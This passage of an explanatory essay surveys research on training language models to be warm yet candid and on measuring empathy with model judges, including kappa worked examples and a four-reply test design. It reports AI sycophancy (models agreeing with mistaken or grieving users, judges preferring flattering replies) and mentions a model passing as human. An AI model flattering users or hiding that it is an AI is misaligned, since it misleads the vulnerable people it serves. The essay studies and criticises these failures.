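Shi and colleagues tried matching the tone to the task. Their 4,803 new examples used a direct tone for math, logic and law, a professional tone for medicine and safety, a warm tone for emotional support, and a firm tone where the user might want agreement. After this training, Llama resisted the user's view on 9.6% of test questions, up from 3.7%, and the other two models improved by less. All three still gave in more than 90% of the time. On a separate honesty test, one model improved and two got worse.

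This is a weak test of combining warmth with candor, because most of the examples call for only one of them. Training a model to be firm with mistaken users and warm with sad ones doesn't show it how to answer someone who is both mistaken and sad.

In *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cheung and Yang (2026) rewrote users' messages to be more disagreeable and the replies to be warm and calming, so that the training examples included warmth in conversations with some friction. Four small models trained this way complied with fewer harmful requests than the original models and gave warmer replies. When they rewrote only the users' messages, the models generally became safer but no warmer.

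Cheung and Yang tested harmful requests rather than false beliefs. The difference matters because a model can refuse a harmful request warmly without being very candid. In one of their published replies, a model asked how to torture someone says it is really sorry but isn't sure what the user means.

Training a model to take no position doesn't seem to help either. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that models trained to be neutral still affirmed users and didn't challenge their assumptions.

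The most encouraging results come from prompts. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in conversations where a simulated user keeps pressing for agreement. It scored sycophancy separately from whether the model responded suitably to the user's feelings. With an ordinary prompt, the models were sycophantic in 26% to 64% of the scenarios designed to test for it.

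A prompt that put accuracy first cut Gemini 3.8 Flash's sycophancy rate from 64% to 7%, but the model's rate of failing to respond suitably to feelings rose from 5.5% to 42%. A third prompt asked for both firmness and warmth. It reduced sycophancy to 25%, and none of the four models tested with it mishandled the user's feelings in more than 2 of 110 scenarios. Pulipaka and colleagues tuned that prompt to their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere. They also say nobody has yet established a way to fix sycophancy through training.

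### Writing a kind disagreement

Prompts could still help developers produce better demonstrations. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) studied replies to Reddit users who had asked whether they were in the wrong. The researchers had models rewrite replies that answered yes to make them more receptive, that is, to show that the writer had considered the other person's view. The verdict stayed the same in 98% of the rewritten human comments.

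In a separate experiment, 200 people rated the receptive versions of human comments 1.5 points higher on a seven-point scale. Receptive versions of model-written replies gained only 0.13 points. Readers who thought the person being criticized was in the wrong also preferred the receptive versions overall, though none of these readers was that person.

Simply asking a model to be more receptive could also make it give in more often. Isley and colleagues avoided this by having the model settle on its judgment before writing the reply. A developer could collect demonstrations the same way, by asking an expert to decide what is true before thinking about how to say it.

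Suppose a user writes, "Dad had a heart attack on Saturday and I just stood there. If I'd told him to keep coughing, he'd still be alive, wouldn't he?" The idea that coughing helps is a hoax. The Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the warmth experiment, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), gives an example of a warm model calling the idea "an interesting response." Agreeing with this user would tell them they could have saved their father. A good reply might say, "I'm so sorry about your dad. Coughing doesn't stop a heart attack, so telling him to do it wouldn't have saved him."

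The truth is a relief in that case, but the developer also needs examples where it is unwelcome. Another user might write, "She says she wants no contact, but I know she's testing me. I'm going to wait outside her office tomorrow." A kind reply could be, "That must have been awful to hear. I don't think it's a test, though, and finding you outside her office could frighten her. Please don't go."

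If every sad user in the training set is mistaken, the model may learn to contradict anyone who sounds upset. The set therefore needs matching cases in which the user is right, such as a grieving son who believes he was right to call an ambulance immediately. The wording should vary too. Some users should be very distressed, because *Auditing Support Strategies in LLMs through Grounded Multi-Turn Social Simulation* (2026) found that a model taught less and comforted more as its estimate of the user's distress rose.

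Common ways of choosing demonstrations could remove these examples. ESConv's filters favored conversations after which the person felt better, but the man who wanted to wait outside the office might leave the conversation feeling worse. Raters who judge replies by tone may also miss the opposite mistake. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) points out that a reply can endorse someone's view in language that sounds like emotional support. It would help to have one person check whether the reply is true and another judge how it would feel to receive it.

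## Judging whether a reply is empathic

A developer who has trained a model to comfort people may have thousands of its replies to check. Experts are too slow and expensive for that, so developers usually choose between paid crowd workers and a model judge. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) compared both with experts on 200 text conversations in which one person described a problem and another offered support. The later Lend an Ear experiment cites this study to justify relying on a model's scores.

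### Three experts, a crowd and a model

Kumar and colleagues took 50 conversations from each of four collections, each with its own set of questions, 21 in total. Three of the researchers served as the experts: two senior communications professors and a junior colleague. The experts, crowd workers and Gemini 2.5 Pro all answered the same questions. Gemini first received some guidance on empathic communication and three examples that experts had scored.

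The table shows the six questions from a pilot of Lend an Ear. The figures are weighted kappas, so 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The figure for two experts is the median of the three possible pairs.

| What the supporter did | Two experts | Experts and model | Experts and crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraged the person to say more | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Gave advice nobody asked for | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
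| Turned the conversation to themselves | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| Acknowledged emotions | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Showed understanding | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| Dismissed emotions | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Median of all 21 questions | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

The experts agreed most about what was visible in the text, such as a question or a piece of advice, and less about whether the supporter had shown understanding, which may depend on what the supporter meant and how the other person took it. On a similar question from another collection, agreement was only 0.29.

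The model's measured agreement with the experts is higher than their agreement with each other, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. Kumar and colleagues compared each expert with one other expert, but compared the model with the median of all three, which is less erratic than a single expert. An appendix also gives lower agreement figures for the same model and type of prompt, with a median of 0.53.

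The model did worst at judging whether a reply dismissed emotions, where its agreement with the experts was barely above chance. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better. This weakness is serious because a dismissive remark can spoil an otherwise kind reply, and the results of Lend an Ear partly depend on GPT-4o's scores for this behavior.

Crowd workers were more generous than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. When one supporter wrote, "Yea, we all wish things were different," the experts considered it dismissive. Only one of four crowd workers agreed. Of the other three, one thought it acknowledged the person's emotions, one that it encouraged them to say more, and one that it showed understanding.

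But the experts aren't necessarily a better guide to how a reply feels. In one collection, the people who had described their problems also rated the replies they received. Crowd workers' ratings agreed somewhat with theirs (a median of 0.33), while the experts' ratings barely agreed (0.11). Kumar and colleagues suspect that recipients and crowd workers both inflated their ratings to be polite. They may be right, but a developer still can't use a model judge that matches the experts to find out whether anyone felt comforted.

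More recent model judges do fairly well on at least one subtle behavior, endorsing the user's version of events. *What Users Cannot See* had GPT-5.6 answer about 3,000 Reddit posts as a friend and again as a therapist. Both roles produced more soothing replies than the default, but the friend endorsed the user's version more often, and the therapist offered other ways of seeing it. On endorsement, two model judges from 2026 had kappas of 0.63 and 0.65 with the average of two clinically trained raters, whose kappa with each other was 0.40. Ordinary readers missed 12 of 30 endorsements that both trained raters had found. They also rated the friend and the therapist about equally helpful.

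### When 90% agreement means almost nothing

Raw agreement can hide a problem like the one with dismissive replies. In an invented example, an expert and a model read the same 100 replies and answer two yes-or-no questions about each.

| Question | Both say yes | Only the expert does | Only the model does | Both say no | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
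| Does the reply ask an open question? | 45 | 5 | 5 | 45 | 90% | 50% | 0.80 |
| Does it dismiss emotions? | 1 | 5 | 5 | 89 | 90% | 89% | 0.11 |

The expert and the model each labeled 6 of the 100 replies dismissive, but the model found only one of the expert's six. They agreed on 90% of replies, and by chance alone they would agree on 88.72% (0.06 × 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.94). Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is therefore (0.90 − 0.8872) / (1 − 0.8872), or 0.11. A model that never labeled a reply dismissive would agree with the expert on 94% of replies, but its kappa would be 0.

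Kappa becomes unstable when a behavior is rare. If the expert and the model had agreed on three dismissive replies instead of one, kappa for dismissing emotions would have risen from 0.17 to 0.47. The 0.17 may also be imprecise because it comes from only 50 real conversations.

For ratings on a scale, Kumar and colleagues used the weighted version, which squares the size of each disagreement. A gap of two points therefore counts four times as much as a gap of one:

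*κ*w = 1 − (average squared disagreement / average squared disagreement expected by chance).

### Length, lists and tone

A judge could reach a high kappa with experts by responding only to a reply's wording, because people who know what to say usually also say it well. To check what a judge responds to, researchers exaggerate one feature of a reply and try to keep the rest the same.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared how models and people chose between replies that differed in length, use of lists, jargon, vagueness or agreement with the user. The models' choices conflicted with the choice most human raters made about 39% of the time. Model judges chose the more flattering reply in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, while people chose it about half the time.

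*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) gave five AI judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one with formatting such as lists. On a sample of 30 pairs, four of the judges chose the formatted answer between 73% and 97% of the time, compared with an average of 57% for two people. When the answers differed in length, three judges preferred the padded ones, GPT-4o had almost no preference, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter ones.

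All of those judges date from 2025 or earlier, and some of the biases have since faded. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, counted how many verdicts flipped after a change that shouldn't matter, minus those that flipped when the judge simply saw the same pair again. They tested five judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Per 100 verdicts:

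- Swapping the order of the answers flipped at most 6.
- Padding the worse answer flipped at most 3, but padding the better one flipped 10 to 19, so these judges now tend to penalize padding.
- Rewriting an answer in an emotional tone flipped 29 to 38, nearly always to the emotional answer's disadvantage.

Penalizing the tone may be reasonable, because these were math and science questions. One rewritten answer about the price of two cars began, "Seriously? Do I have to spell it out for you?" The rewriting may also have made some answers less clear. Lukassen and colleagues warn that their results may not apply where there is no correct answer, so the same judges might well reward an emotional tone in a comforting reply.

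Developers can retrain a judge on pairs of replies in which the padded or flattering one is labeled worse. Bharadwaj and colleagues did this with reward models, which still disagreed with human raters 32.5% of the time, down from 39.4%. Soumik had judges reason step by step, fill in a rubric and see each pair in both orders. On a general test, this raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with people by 11.5 percentage points, but two of the other judges showed no clear gain.

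The effect of style on people's judgments can also be corrected statistically. On Chatbot Arena, people vote for the better of two replies. The site's operator, Arena, estimated how much length and formatting affected the votes so it could rank models without that influence. Length had the largest effect. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* reports that when the site also corrected for sentiment and emoji, expressive models such as Grok-3 fell in the ranking and the plainer Claude 3.7 rose. Compar:IA, a similar French site, corrects for length and formatting by default. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) reports that switching this correction on or off substantially changes the ranking of several prominent models.

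These corrections apply to people's votes because people, like model judges, respond to style. The corrections can remove real quality that goes with length or warmth, a particular risk with comforting replies.

### Telling people that an AI wrote it

Ratings also depend on who people think wrote the reply. *AI can help people feel heard* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024) found that AI-written messages made recipients feel more heard than human-written ones, but that recipients felt less heard once they realized a message came from an AI. Untrained people wrote the human messages in that study, according to USC (2024). GPT-4o also outscored mental health professionals in *Empathy on Demand* (2026), a study of support after verbal harassment. Its replies averaged 5.25 for emotional validation, and theirs averaged 4.07.

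Other researchers isolated the effect of the label by giving everyone AI-written replies but telling half the participants that a person had written theirs, as Harvard D3 describes. *People Prefer Human Empathy, Even When AI Says the Same Thing*, from Neuroscience News, reports that across nine experiments with more than 6,000 people, participants found replies more supportive when they were labeled as human, especially if the replies expressed care or shared the participant's emotions.

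A developer should not tell raters whether a person or an AI wrote each reply when comparing people's demonstrations with a model's, or when testing whether training improved the replies themselves. Otherwise, the raters' feelings about AI will affect the scores. But to predict how a product will affect its users, the developer should tell raters that an AI wrote the replies, because users will know that.

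Labeling replies as AI-written may also change which one readers prefer. "My heart aches for you" could do well in a blind test and badly once readers know that a program wrote it, so the developer should run the labeled test before choosing a version to release. Letting the model pass as human might recover the higher ratings, but doing so would deceive the people the model is supposed to comfort.

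### Four replies to one message

To test whether a judge responds to good judgment or to empathic wording, a developer can write some replies that show good judgment in plain words and others that sound empathic but show poor judgment. Suppose a user writes, "I failed my nursing exam again. My next shift is in ten minutes and I can't stop crying. What do I do?" Good judgment here means helping with the next ten minutes, so a study plan would be badly timed, even if it were sensible.

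| | Good wording | Poor wording |
|---|---|---|
| **Good judgment** | I'm so sorry about the exam. Splash some cold water on your face and ask your manager for five minutes before you start. The rest can wait until tonight. | Regrets regarding the exam. Cold water should be applied to the face and a five-minute delay to the shift should be requested from management. Other matters can be addressed tonight. |
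| **Poor judgment** | I'm so sorry about the exam. Tell me which topics you found hardest, and we'll make you a study plan so you feel ready when you take it again. | Regrets regarding the exam. The most difficult topics should be identified and a study plan should be produced so that adequate preparation is achieved before the next attempt is made. |

All four replies are 29 or 30 words long, so length can't explain a difference in scores. The judge rates each one separately, from 0 to 10. The effect of judgment is the average score of the two replies with good judgment minus the average of the two with poor judgment. The effect of wording is the same calculation for good and poor wording. These scores are invented:

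| | Judge of substance | Judge of surface style |
|---|---|---|
| Good judgment, good wording | 9 | 9 |
| Good judgment, poor wording | 7 | 4 |
| Poor judgment, good wording | 4 | 8 |
| Poor judgment, poor wording | 2 | 3 |
| **Effect of judgment** | 8 − 3 = 5 | 6.5 − 5.5 = 1 |
| **Effect of wording** | 6.5 − 4.5 = 2 | 8.5 − 3.5 = 5 |

Both judges give a 9 to the reply that gets everything right, so a developer who tested only such replies couldn't tell the judges apart. They differ on replies whose judgment and wording conflict. The judge of surface style gives the kindly worded study plan twice the score of the clumsy but useful reply.

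Wording should have some effect on the rating, because a cold reply is worse for someone in tears. The developer could reasonably aim for the effect wording has when people who have been in similar situations rate the same replies.

Experts should first confirm which reply to each message shows better judgment, working from a neutral description of what each reply does. They will sometimes disagree, as OpenAI's clinicians did, and the developer should leave out any messages they disagree about. The developer should then average the effects over several dozen messages and have the judge score everything twice to see how much its scores vary by chance.

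### Changing one fact

A judge could still pass this test by favoring calming steps over study plans in every situation. To rule that out, the developer can keep the four replies and change the message: "I failed my nursing exam again. My next attempt is in ten days and I can't stop crying. What do I do?" Only two words differ, but now the study plan is useful, and asking the manager for five minutes makes no sense.

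A judge that scores substance should reverse its ranking. Suppose it now gives 3 and 1 to the replies about the shift, and 8 and 6 to the study plans (these scores are also invented). If we keep the original labels for good and poor judgment, the effect of judgment goes from 5 to −5. A judge that scores surface style would give the same scores as before, so the effect would stay at 1.

Lukassen and colleagues also included a change that should reverse the verdict, replacing the reasoning in the better answer with nonsense but keeping its conclusion. The five judges from 2026 missed this in only about 2 to 10 of 100 cases, so their verdicts do depend on substance, at least in math and science.

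The two messages can also test the trained model because, like the look-alike requests in tests of refusals, they use nearly the same words but call for different responses. A model that learned only to say "I'm so sorry" and suggest deep breaths will answer both in much the same way.

Without asking anyone to rate empathy, a developer can test whether the model's replies depend on a fact that should change them. The model replies to two messages that differ in that fact. The developer removes words that merely repeat the message, such as "shift", then shows readers one reply and both messages and asks which message the reply answers. If the readers are right only about half the time, the model probably ignored the fact.
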